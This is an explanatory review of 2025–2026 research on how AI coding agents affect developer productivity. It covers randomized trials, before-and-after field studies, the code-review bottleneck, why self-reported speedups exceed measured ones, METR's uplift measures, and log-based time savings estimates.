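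Anthropic recruited only people who weren't using agents, which avoided asking anybody to give them up. But this excluded enthusiasts, so the result describes late adopters. The two groups also differed only modestly in their use of AI. Among the researchers given Claude Code, 42% reported using AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. For data cleaning, the shares were 34% and 25%. A modest difference in use can produce only a modest difference in output unless the tool is extremely powerful. Six months is also a short time in which to finish a paper, so an increase in papers may still appear later.

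Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had already adopted agents. They produced more research than those who hadn't, but they may have been more productive even before they adopted agents.

### Before and after adoption

Most evidence on current agents comes from records of real work without randomization. Researchers compare each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then subtract the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over the same months:

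effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

Economists call this difference-in-differences. It removes the effects of lasting differences between people and of anything that affects everyone at once, such as a holiday. It can't separate the tool's effect from that of another change that happens at the same time. For example, a developer who starts using an agent in the week a big coding project begins will produce more code for both reasons.

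An early study of this kind looked at open-source projects whose developers adopted Cursor. Output, measured in commits and lines of code, rose at first, but the gain had faded by the second month and was gone by the third. The code also became more complex, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) notes in its review of the evidence that this increase lasted. Complex code is harder to change, which may be one reason the gain in output disappeared.

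Microsoft's engineers kept their gain for longer. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied the company's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, two agents that developers run from a text terminal. They used engineers who never tried either tool to predict how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without the tools. Between January and April 2026, the adopters merged 24% more than predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the team repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025, they found an effect of about −1%, which suggests that the method doesn't produce false gains.

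These engineers had had Copilot in their code editors for years, so the 24% is what agents added to older AI tools, and the gain over working with no AI could be larger. The engineers also merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more when they used one on five or more days. Part of this pattern would exist even if the agent did nothing, because an engineer who codes more in a given week has more reasons to open the agent and more pull requests to merge. Murphy-Hill and colleagues work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub, and they disclose this as a possible influence on the study.

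### A company that set out to double its output

Gains were larger at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that it would use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI tools without limits on use. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month. How much of the increase AI caused depends on the comparison:

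| Comparison | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Merged pull requests per engineer, April 2026 against early 2025 | 2.31x |
| Pull requests written per active developer, same months | 2.09x |
| Each developer before and after adopting AI, at April 2026 levels of use | 1.72x |
| The same, after removing changes that affected the whole company in a given month | 1.46x |
| Average effect of adoption, judged only against colleagues who had not yet adopted | 1.14x to 1.18x |

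The first two rows include the effects of everything that changed at the company, such as a new target that everybody knew about. He et al. prefer the estimate of 1.46x. The two estimates in the last row are probably too low, because they treat the steep rise of early 2026 as a company-wide trend when AI may have caused much of it. They are also not statistically significant. All five figures describe the same company, so journalists could cite the same study to report that AI doubled its output or that AI raised it by 15%.

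Developers produced about 12% more when they started using AI and roughly twice as much after nine months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 during those months, so the team could not separate the effect of better models from that of developers' growing experience. When the team tested a made-up model release in August 2025, they found as large an effect as for the real ones.

A target for pull requests can lead people to split their work into smaller ones, so He and colleagues checked whether this had happened. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, the opposite of what splitting would produce. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. These checks make simple gaming of the target unlikely, but longer code isn't necessarily more useful. In METR's first trial, developers also wrote more lines when they could use AI, although the tasks took them longer.

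Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the second figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. This fits the slowdown in METR's first trial, where the open-source projects were about ten years old on average. The slowdown and the doubling therefore come partly from different kinds of code, as well as from tools about a year apart.

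Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. With about 44 pull requests per developer in April, that is roughly $19 per pull request, more than ten times the figure nine months earlier. Inference was still cheap compared with labor, since $19 buys less than 12 minutes of a programmer's time at $100 an hour.

### The review bottleneck

At the same company, the number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. People coped partly by reviewing less. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%.

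The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. This is only weak evidence against a collapse in quality, because flaws that make code harder to maintain may take years to cause trouble and the company's records contained no data on service failures.

Reviewers elsewhere describe the same pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 78% of the 239 code reviewers surveyed reported more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. The survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no association between using AI for review and an end to this difficulty. Interviews suggested that people turn to AI review because they already have too much to review, which would hide some of its benefit in a survey like this.

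Writing more code has a limited effect on what a company delivers if the later steps still need people. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured this effect in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The figures below are for developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own.

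| Outcome | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3x |

Developers who adopt all three kinds of tool are probably unusually keen, and matching on past activity may not fully correct for that. Their keenness is a weaker explanation for the steady decline down the table, because all six numbers come from the same people.

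Demirer and colleagues explain the decline by treating AI's output and human effort as complements, like flour and eggs in a cake. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when two inputs work only in fixed proportions and large when one can easily replace the other. The team estimated 0.25, close to fixed proportions. If code and human effort have equal weight, which is an assumption made here to keep the arithmetic simple, an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

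output = [½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³]^(−1/3)

Starting from one unit each of code and human effort, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and ten times as much code raises it by 26%. Without more human effort, even unlimited code can't raise output by more than 26%. Raising it further requires people to spend more effort on review and release, or AI to take over those steps too. AI is already doing some of that work at the company that set out to double its output, so the 0.25 elasticity describes how developers worked up to early 2026 and may not hold for long.

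The team counted more new apps in the Apple, Google and Chrome stores, but customers' total use of new apps in the three months after release did not rise. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

The pattern is similar inside firms. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from 718 firms up to March 2026. After firms adopted AI agents, pull requests rose by 23%, but the number of completed work items in the firms' task trackers did not rise significantly. The data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton also predicted how long each item should take and found no sign that items had become larger. Code reviews took longer, contained more comments and more often ended in a request for changes.

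Their estimates average over everyone at a firm, including people who rarely used the agents, so the effect on regular users is probably larger. But averaging can't explain the gap between code and completed work, because it lowers both estimates. Chen and Stratton also found no significant change in employment, and can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff.

### Why counts and times disagree

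Researchers use very different measures of productivity. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 of them in the literature on AI coding assistants, while a typical study uses five. METR's trials measure how long a task takes, and most field studies count finished changes. The two are related:

changes per week = (coding hours ÷ hours per task) × tasks in progress at once × changes per task

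The formula uses the hours a task takes from start to finish. A developer who codes for 20 hours a week might finish ten two-hour tasks, each with one pull request. With agents, each task takes three hours from start to finish, but the developer runs three at once and so finishes 20 a week. A study could correctly report a 50% increase in time per task by timing each task from start to finish, a doubling of output by counting pull requests, or a 50% decrease in time per task by counting only the developer's active time, which has fallen to one hour per task.

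Pull request counts can also rise because people choose different work. Suppose AI cuts the time for each of the developer's usual tasks by 20%, to 96 minutes, and no agents run in parallel. The developer spends 18 hours a week on usual tasks and two hours on six small repairs that nobody would have made before. That makes 17.25 pull requests a week instead of ten, a 73% increase, although AI raised the speed on the usual tasks by only 25%. Some of Microsoft's engineers reported taking on work they had previously put off or would never have attempted.

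AI can also save time without raising output counts. If reviewers can approve only ten pull requests a week, halving the time it takes to write one leaves the number of merged changes at ten. The developer may spend the saved hours on design or meetings, which a count of pull requests doesn't measure.

Neither measure normally includes the reviewer's time. METR's trials, for example, left out the hours of the colleague who read the code. Suppose AI cuts the author's time from 120 minutes to 90 but doubles the reviewer's from 20 to 40. The author's time falls by 25%, but total labor falls by only 7%, from 140 minutes to 130. If the review grows to 60 minutes, the pull request takes ten more minutes of labor than it did without AI.

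## Why do people report larger speedups than trials measure?

METR notes that surveys of AI's effect on productivity tend to give larger numbers than field experiments. People may misjudge how much time AI saves them, which researchers can test by comparing people's estimates with measured times on the same tasks. People may also judge the savings correctly but answer a different question, because they think of the work they do now that they have AI, while a trial times work that someone chose beforehand. Researchers can test for this by asking the same people several questions. Both tests have found supporting evidence, so both explanations are at least partly right.

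### Misjudged time on the same tasks

Developers in the 2025 trial believed AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased their time by 19%, a gap of 39 percentage points. They can't have been thinking of different work, because Becker and colleagues asked about tasks the developers had listed in advance.

The developers could predict fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times on tasks with AI and 0.59 on tasks without it. Judging the effect of AI is harder than knowing that a new feature takes longer than a small repair, because it requires estimating how long the same task would have taken without AI. On average, each developer did eight or nine tasks with AI and seven without, and these ranged from minutes to hours. Nobody could reliably notice a 19% difference across so few and such varied tasks, even with a written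 log, so experience did little to correct the developers' initial optimism.

The researchers can't identify the individual tasks on which AI helped either, because they have only one completion time for each task. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) re-analyzed the trial's public data and calculated that AI could have shortened anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

Experiments on very short tasks have found the same kind of error in much larger groups. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used 24 tasks that people can finish alone in under five minutes, such as naming five Olympic medalists. Some participants predicted how long the tasks would take with and without an AI chatbot. Others were randomly assigned to do the tasks with or without the chatbot.

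| | Predicted time | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99 seconds | 94 seconds |
| With AI | 43 seconds | 86 seconds |
| Speed multiplier | 2.3x | 1.09x |

People predicted their own speed without AI well, but they expected tasks with AI to take half the time they actually took. The chatbot answered quickly, but participants spent an average of 49 seconds writing the prompt and 38 seconds dealing with the reply. On the easier half of the tasks, AI made people ten seconds slower. Participants expected help from another person to save only 11 seconds, less than they expected from AI.

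Using the chatbot didn't correct the error. In a further experiment, participants did two tasks, either with AI or alone, and then chose whether to use AI on later tasks. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for the others, and were more convinced that it was faster.

These experiments are only a rough guide to errors in worker surveys. Half a minute of typing matters much more in a 90-second task than in a two-hour one. The participants also made predictions, while survey respondents look back on months of work. Most respondents know roughly how many hours they worked with AI but have to guess how long the same work would have taken without it. In the experiments, people guessed the time without AI correctly and underestimated the time with it.

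### Effort and elapsed time

A task that takes less effort may seem to take less time. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an earlier report on 1,237 participants, measured both effort and time. People rated how demanding each task was on a seven-point scale, and the average rating was 0.61 points lower with AI. Effort fell significantly on 15 of the 24 tasks, but time fell significantly on only three. The correlation between time and effort was 0.26, so anyone who judges time by effort will often be wrong.

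Participants expected AI to save them more than two minutes on a logic puzzle. It slowed them down by almost two minutes, because GPT-4o gave long, confusing answers that they had to work through. Today's models would probably do better on that puzzle, but long answers still take time to read.

Yu and colleagues suggest that lower effort is one source of the misjudgment. Their design can't show this directly, because different people made the predictions and did the tasks. Participants who said they disliked thinking did expect larger savings from AI, which is some indirect support. But the experts who forecast the result of the 2025 trial had not done any of the tasks, and they expected AI to save even more time than the developers expected. Their mistake must have come from a general belief about AI, which the developers may have shared before they started.

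Lower effort might also explain why people feel more productive when records of their output don't change. *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (2026) describes a study of NAV IT, a Norwegian public-sector IT organization, in which Stray and colleagues examined two years of activity in 703 code repositories. They found no statistically significant increase in activity after the staff got AI assistants, although the staff said they were more productive. This is weaker evidence of misjudgment than the 2025 trial, because commits and lines of code don't measure time, and a real gain could be too small to detect.

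However, people's estimates of time saved don't simply reflect how satisfied they are with a tool. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), 86% of the 2,898 engineers who answered questions about GitHub Copilot were satisfied with it, but about 60% said it saved them less than an hour. Many evidently liked it for reasons other than saving time.

### Work that the worker leaves out

A person can also report a time accurately but count only part of the work. One participant in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a survey of developers, drafted a 90-page document in 20 minutes with AI. Finishing it, including review, took two days instead of two weeks. If two weeks means ten working days, the speedup was 5x. Someone who counted only the 20 minutes of drafting would report a far larger speedup.

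People may report larger speedups because they leave some of the work to others. Lijo imagines two analysts who use AI to write a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings, which takes 90 minutes by hand. One analyst checks the draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes, a 2.6x speedup. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes, a 15x speedup, but leaves both wrong figures in the brief. Both analysts can report their times correctly, but the second has left the corrections to whoever finds the mistakes.

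For this reason Lijo wants studies to report extra errors alongside the time saved, and to calculate how expensive an error has to be before the tool stops paying:

break-even cost of an error = time saved per task ÷ extra errors per task

If AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if each extra error takes less than 600 minutes (18 ÷ 0.03), or ten hours, to deal with on average. Most surveys ask about the time saved but not about the errors, which the respondent may never hear of.

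People who trust AI too much will check its work less and so look faster. Lijo tested this with an AI model as the reviewer. When Lijo told the model that errors in the drafts were a tenth as common as they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate. It also let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, up from none. An experiment on people is needed to show whether they respond as strongly.

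Two people can also summarize the same times differently. Suppose a developer does four one-hour tasks and one six-hour task. With AI, the short tasks take 75 minutes each and the long one takes three hours. The total falls from ten hours to eight, so the developer can truthfully report a saving of 20%. But AI slowed four of the five tasks, and the average change in time per task is +10%. A regression on the logarithms of the times, the method in the 2025 trial, would give about +4%. Different summaries don't explain the gap in that trial, because Lijo found a slowdown of 19% or 24% in its data, depending on the summary.

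### Three kinds of uplift

People can report a larger gain than a trial measures even if they count all the work and estimate every task's duration correctly, because AI changes which tasks they do. METR distinguishes three measures of uplift, the factor by which AI raises productivity. Old tasks are those a person would do in a typical day without AI, and new tasks are those the same person chooses once AI is available, including any they still do by hand.

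uplift on old tasks = time the old tasks take without AI ÷ time they take with AI

uplift on new tasks = time the new tasks would take without AI ÷ time they take with AI

uplift in value = value of a day's output with AI ÷ value of a day's output without AI

METR gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing pull requests, where each document or pull request takes an hour. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't change the time a document takes. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests a day instead of four of each.

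The old tasks would take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. The new tasks would have taken twelve hours without AI and take eight with it, an uplift of 50%. For the value, METR assumes that the engineer needs both kinds of output and that one can only partly make up for the other:

value = √(documents × pull requests)

The value rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) = 5.66, an uplift of 41%.

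In METR's second example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document still takes one hour. The value formula is the same, so the engineer again spends four hours on pull requests and four on documents.

| | Pull requests 2x as fast | Pull requests 5x as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Daily output without AI | 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 4 documents, 0.8 pull requests |
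| Daily output with AI | 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 4 documents, 4 pull requests |
| Uplift on old tasks | +33% (1.33x) | +67% (1.67x) |
| Uplift in value | +41% (1.41x) | +124% (2.24x) |
| Uplift on new tasks | +50% (1.5x) | +200% (3x) |

The three measures are fairly close when AI changes the cost of the work a little, and far apart when it changes it a lot. They come in the same order both times:

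uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

The first example shows why. With AI, the engineer could keep the old mix and do a third more of everything, which would raise the value by a third. The best mix must raise it by at least that much, which gives the lower limit. The upper limit comes from asking how much of the new mix the engineer could produce without AI. Eight hours would be enough for only two-thirds of it, or 2.67 documents and 5.33 pull requests, worth 3.77. Before AI, the engineer produced a value of 4 instead, because four of each was a better use of the day. Two-thirds of the new output is therefore worth no more than the old output, so the new output is worth at most 1.5 times the old.

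The engineer in the second example would say that this week's work would have taken three times as long without AI. A trial that timed the old mix of work would find a speedup of 1.67x. Both figures are correct because they measure different mixes of work. METR thinks the tasks in its trials lay somewhere between the old and new mixes, because developers listed them knowing that AI existed.

The difference between old and new tasks can't explain why people think AI sped them up when it slowed them down. In METR's model, no task takes longer with AI, so the uplift on old tasks can't be below 1x. But the 2025 trial found an uplift of 0.84x on a fixed set of tasks, and only misjudgment can explain why the developers thought they were faster.

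### When the order fails

In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove the inequality for a person who has the same working time before and after and chooses the mix of tasks that produces the most value. They also assume that value grows in proportion to output, so that twice as much of everything is worth twice as much.

The last assumption often fails, since a team may have little use for a second report on the same subject. If the value of the engineer's output grows only with the square root of its amount, the uplift in value in the first example is 19%, less than the 33% on old tasks. Cunningham and Whitfill avoid this problem by measuring value as the extra time a person would have to work without AI to be equally well off. This measure also makes sense when value has no natural unit.

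METR points out that people choose tasks based on what they believe about AI rather than its real effect. Suppose the engineer in the first example wrongly thinks AI is excellent at documents, and so spends six hours a day on them and two on pull requests. The engineer then produces six documents and four pull requests, which would have taken ten hours without AI. The uplift on new tasks is therefore 25%, below the 33% on old tasks. The uplift in value is only 22%, so the earlier ordering of the three measures no longer holds.

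The two explanations for large self-reported speedups are therefore not independent. The inequality holds for people who know how much AI helps with each task, and the 2025 trial shows that experienced developers may not know this. METR lists other reasons why the inequality could fail. People may spend hours learning a tool that isn't yet worth the time, and employees may not be trying to maximize the value of their output.

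### Cadillac tasks

The gap between value and speed is largest for Cadillac tasks, which people do only because AI has made them quick. METR gives the example of a small website that would take 30 times as long to build without AI. If a researcher spends four hours of a 40-hour week on the website and AI doesn't affect the other 36 hours, the week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours without AI. The uplift on new tasks is 156/40 = 3.9x, although AI sped up only a tenth of the week's work.

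The uplift in value depends on what the website is worth. It must be worth at least four hours of the researcher's other work, or building it was a mistake, and less than 120 hours, or the researcher would have built it before. If it is worth six hours, the week produced as much value as 42 ordinary hours, an uplift of 1.05x. The 3.9x figure is a correct measure of the uplift in time, but it gives almost no information about how much more useful the researcher has become.

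In theory this overstatement has no limit, because the time without AI can be arbitrarily long for a task that nobody would otherwise have done. Cunningham and Whitfill describe how one of them started building personal apps with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. Earlier tools, including Cursor and Claude Opus 4, had not made it worth the effort. Months of work now took minutes, which felt like an enormous gain. But this person had written almost no such apps before, which is evidence that they weren't worth much compared with the effort of writing them.

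Cunningham and Whitfill think Cadillac tasks help explain why workers report feeling two to ten times as productive while economic growth stays modest. This is plausible, but limited use of AI is a simpler explanation for part of the gap. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 US adults in the summer of 2026 and found that 55% of workers don't use AI regularly for their jobs. Growth would be modest even if the other 45% judged their own gains correctly.

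Some of the new tasks that people take on because AI makes them quick turn out to be valuable. A researcher may run an analysis that was never worth a week of work and find an important error in a paper. The calculation with old and new tasks gives a range for the value of the extra work, but only someone who knows the work can judge where in that range it falls.

### Asking the same people about speed and value

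Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. To measure speed, METR asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. To measure value, it asked how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to replace them, and what fraction of the value would remain without AI.

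The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the question. Asking the same people about value instead of speed therefore lowered the median answer by a third to a half, which is direct evidence that much of a large self-reported speedup comes from how people interpret the question. METR had expected an even larger difference, because a few Cadillac tasks like the website should have raised the speed answers much further.

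The 1.4x to 2x figures are still self-reported, and METR checked the responses for signs of carelessness. It gave responses points for suspicious answers, such as work hours that added up to more than 150% of the total or more years of experience with AI agents than with AI tools in general. It removed 10 of the 359 responses. About a third of respondents had no suspicious answers. Removing more or fewer responses didn't change most of the results, although the 3x median could shift with the cutoff.

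Answers to the value questions were moderately correlated with each other, though respondents might have noticed that the questions overlapped and adjusted their answers to match. The question about months and the question about the remaining fraction should give about the same multiplier, since someone who would have needed two months would have produced half as much in one. However, the medians differed noticeably, which surprised METR.

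METR also asked people how much of a month's salary they would give up to keep AI tools for that month, and the median answer was 29%. This fits with a large perceived gain, but METR considers it weak evidence. A language model estimated the salaries from people's employers and locations, some respondents offered more than their entire pay, and the benefits of AI at work go mostly to the employer.

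All of these checks compare one opinion with another. Someone who wrongly believes that AI doubles the value of their work will give consistent answers and might pay a lot to keep using it.

### Who answered, and the largest claims

METR found its respondents on GitHub and X, in university directories, and among its own staff and their professional contacts. Its emails had a 2% response rate, so the respondents may have had unusually strong views about AI. About 70% were paid, $200 on average, which may have attracted some people without a special interest in the subject. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code, and they had used AI agents for seven months on average.

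METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. They may know from the 2025 trial that people overestimate and have corrected for it. METR weakly favors this explanation. They may also have corrected too much, do work that AI helps less with, or have less freedom to switch to tasks that suit AI. METR staff and their contacts also replied far more often than strangers did, so this group may include more people who would have ignored an email about AI because it had made little difference to them.

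For seven respondents, at least two of the three value measures were 10x or more. METR looked at each case:

| Cases | What METR concluded |
|---|---|
| 2 | It could see the public work, and was confident that the claims were too high |
| 2 | It was suspicious, because the descriptions went beyond what it thought agents could do |
| 1 | Agents probably did do an impressive amount of work, but this was a gain in speed or quantity rather than value |
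| 2 | It had too little information to judge |

None of the seven claims of a tenfold gain in value held up, but for four of them METR relied on its own impressions or had no evidence. The check covers only the most extreme answers, so we can't use it to judge whether an answer of 2x is also too high.

METR also asked respondents to estimate their uplift in value at other times. The medians were 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027. The 1.3x is almost exactly what developers in the 2025 trial expected from AI, but their measured multiplier was 0.84x. The survey respondents did different work and may really have gained 30%. They may also be misremembering early 2025, just as the trial developers misjudged AI's effect on their work at the time.

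### Hours saved by scientists

Surveys can also ask people for hours saved instead of a multiplier. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK. Those who saved time reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research.

Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week is a modest speedup. The same work would have taken 47 hours without AI, so the multiplier is 1.18x. A 3x speedup on everything would mean that a 40-hour week replaced 120 hours of work and saved 80. Some of the difference is real, because METR's respondents did more programming and many of them used agents. But people may also find it easier to say "three times as fast" than to claim that they saved 80 hours last week.

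The seven-hour average covers only researchers who reported net savings, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, adds that the team recruited the scientists through online panels, so frequent AI users may have been overrepresented. Savings are also very uneven. In the US survey by Lazer and colleagues, the 9% of workers who said they saved eight hours a week or more accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. A sample with too many such people will have a high average even if everyone answers accurately.

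Checking AI output uses up some of the time it saves. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of the scientists who saved time spent more than a tenth of it checking AI output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. The seven hours need no correction if respondents had already subtracted this time. If some had not, a scientist who spent a quarter of the seven hours checking saved a little over five hours, a multiplier of 1.13x.

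The hours saved also don't measure how much more scientists discovered. In the survey, 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments. Codreanu said in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) that the team had not examined the quality of the extra hypotheses, though he suspected many were worth considering. About half of the respondents said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. If a scientist spends seven saved hours on hypotheses that nobody has time to test, those hours have not yet produced much value.

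### Why the gap can't be subtracted

The 39-point gap from 2025 can't be used as a correction for every later survey. It comes from a trial of 16 developers by Becker and colleagues, the only field experiment METR knows of that collected both self-reports and measurements of the same quantity from the same people. The trial is evidence that people are sometimes badly wrong, but it isn't enough to estimate how wrong others will be.

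Even for those developers, the gap between reported and measured speedups is uncertain. The interval for the measured change in task time runs from +2% to +39%, so a reported saving of 20% could be too high by 22 to 59 percentage points. If people in a later survey report a 2x speedup and their error is in the same range, the true multiplier could be between 0.92x and 1.39x.

We also don't know what form the correction should take. The developers thought their tasks took 80% of the no-AI time, but the tasks actually took 119%. We could treat this as an underestimate of 39 percentage points or by a factor of 1.49. Both fit the 2025 result equally well, but they give very different answers for larger claims.

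| Reported speedup | After subtracting 39 points of time saved | After dividing by 1.49 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25x | 0.84x | 0.84x |
| 2x | 1.12x | 1.34x |
| 3x | 1.38x | 2.0x |
| 10x | 2.0x | 6.7x |

Subtracting a fixed number of points from the reported time saving gives absurd results for high speedups. Even if an agent finished a task instantly, the corrected saving would be only 61%, or a speedup of about 2.6x. Dividing the reported speedup by a fixed factor avoids this, but it assumes that people who report 10x overestimate by the same proportion as people who report 1.25x, and there is no evidence for that either.

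Later surveys also ask different questions. The 39 points are the error in people's estimates of time on a fixed list of tasks, so they can't simply be used to correct answers to METR's questions about value. If someone reports 3x for this month's work, part of the difference from a trial result may come from Cadillac tasks, and correcting for misjudged time would treat that part as an error too.

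Some of the difference between surveys and experiments also reflects better AI. According to METR, most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and most of the relevant surveys from 2025 or later. In METR's second trial, some developers reported very high speedups. METR considers such reports unreliable but can't dismiss them, given the selection effects in that trial.

Publishing the 2025 result may have changed how people answer. If METR's staff already lower their estimates because they remember the trial, subtracting the gap from their answers would correct for the same error twice.

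## What can usage logs show without a control group?

Usage logs let researchers study AI's effect on work without asking people how much faster they are. AI companies and employers already have records of what people asked AI to do, when they typed and what the AI produced. These records include work that developers would have kept out of a trial, and METR (2026) lists automated analysis of them among its alternatives to trials. But logs contain no tasks done without AI, so researchers have to estimate how long each task would have taken without it. With thousands of records, they usually have a language model make the estimates, which tend to be too high.

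### Calculating a time savings factor

The time savings factor is a model's estimate of the no-AI time divided by the human time seen in the logs. METR calculated it from 5,305 transcripts of sessions with Claude Code, which seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026:

1. GPT-4o shortened long transcripts by summarizing what the agent did, but kept the changes to the code.
2. GPT-5 read the shortened transcript and worked out which of the user's requests had succeeded.
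3. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce only the successful output.
4. METR divided each person's day into ten-minute windows and counted those in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person was typing to several agents.
5. For each person and day, METR divided the estimated no-AI time by the counted time.

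Someone who typed in 18 ten-minute windows has spent three hours. If GPT-5 estimates 12 hours for the output, the factor for that day is 4x.

The no-AI time excludes failed requests and work that exists only because of the agents, such as configuring them or fixing trivial bugs they introduced. The time a person spent typing about these things still counts as human time, so the factor accounts for the time spent on writing instructions and on failed attempts.

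The ten-minute windows measure a person's working time only roughly. A single short message counts as ten minutes, which understates the factor, and twenty minutes spent reading the agent's code without typing count as zero, which overstates it.

### Seven people at METR

The factors for the seven people ranged from 2.1x to 11.6x, or from about 1.5x to 13x after allowing for chance differences between days. The table's last column is each person's factor multiplied by their hours, roughly how much engineering work the model attributed to them on a typical active day.

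| Person | Hours a day with Claude Code | Main agents running at once | Time savings factor | Credited hours of work a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.3 | 2.32 | 11.6x | 132 |
| B | 4.1 | 1.52 | 6.3x | 26 |
| C | 3.9 | 1.40 | 5.1x | 20 |
| D | 2.0 | 1.17 | 3.9x | 8 |
| E | 3.0 | 1.19 | 3.3x | 10 |
| F | 3.2 | 1.26 | 3.2x | 10 |
| G | 1.3 | 1.05 | 2.1x | 3 |

Person A was active on 26 days, and the model's estimate for this one person comes to about 3,400 hours of engineering in a month, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. It seems unlikely that the output was worth that much. In A's most extreme session, A typed two messages, and an agent evaluated 23 software tools against a specification. The model estimated that this would have taken 785 minutes (about 13 hours) without AI, a factor of 196, but few engineers would have spent that long on the comparison by hand.

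METR checked a model's estimates of how long tasks would take without AI against 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated the times for 26 of their own transcripts, and one estimated them for another eight from the finished code changes and task descriptions. The correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.83. METR notes that this is higher than the 0.67 Anthropic found for developers estimating software tasks, but the two figures measure different things. Anthropic compared estimates with logged working times, while METR compared the model's estimates with people's estimates of work that nobody had timed. Correlation also ignores errors of scale, so doubling every model estimate would not change it. In most of the 34 cases, the model's estimate was longer than the person's.

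METR gives several reasons for this. The model tends to count a request as successful if the user left without complaining. It also processes each transcript separately, so when someone gives up and starts again in a new session, it may count the same work twice.

METR also asked several staff members at the end of a workday how many times faster Claude Code had made them on that day's tasks. All of their answers were lower than the speedup estimated from the logs, most by more than chance would explain. Self-reports were too high in the 2025 trial, so the log method probably overstates these people's gains even more than self-reports would.

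The no-AI time also includes work that nobody would have done by hand. Of the eight code changes one staff member estimated, 3.5 would not have existed without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated no-AI time. If that person's factor was 5x and the extra work was worth nothing, the factor for the remaining output would be about 2.7x.

METR therefore calls the time savings factor a soft upper bound on how much more productive AI makes someone. It is soft because a person might gain more from AI in work that Claude Code doesn't record, such as research in a chat window. METR thinks this is unlikely for its own staff.

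### Two answers from the same 4x

Most of METR's staff don't code with an agent all day, so a factor for coding has to be converted into one for the whole day. METR gives the example of a researcher who codes with Claude Code for four hours at 4x and spends the other four hours in meetings, which AI doesn't speed up. Without AI, the day's output would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours:

20 ÷ 8 = 2.5x

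Now suppose instead that the researcher spent half of each day coding before AI existed, and still does the same work. The four hours of coding now take one hour and the meetings still take four:

8 ÷ 5 = 1.6x

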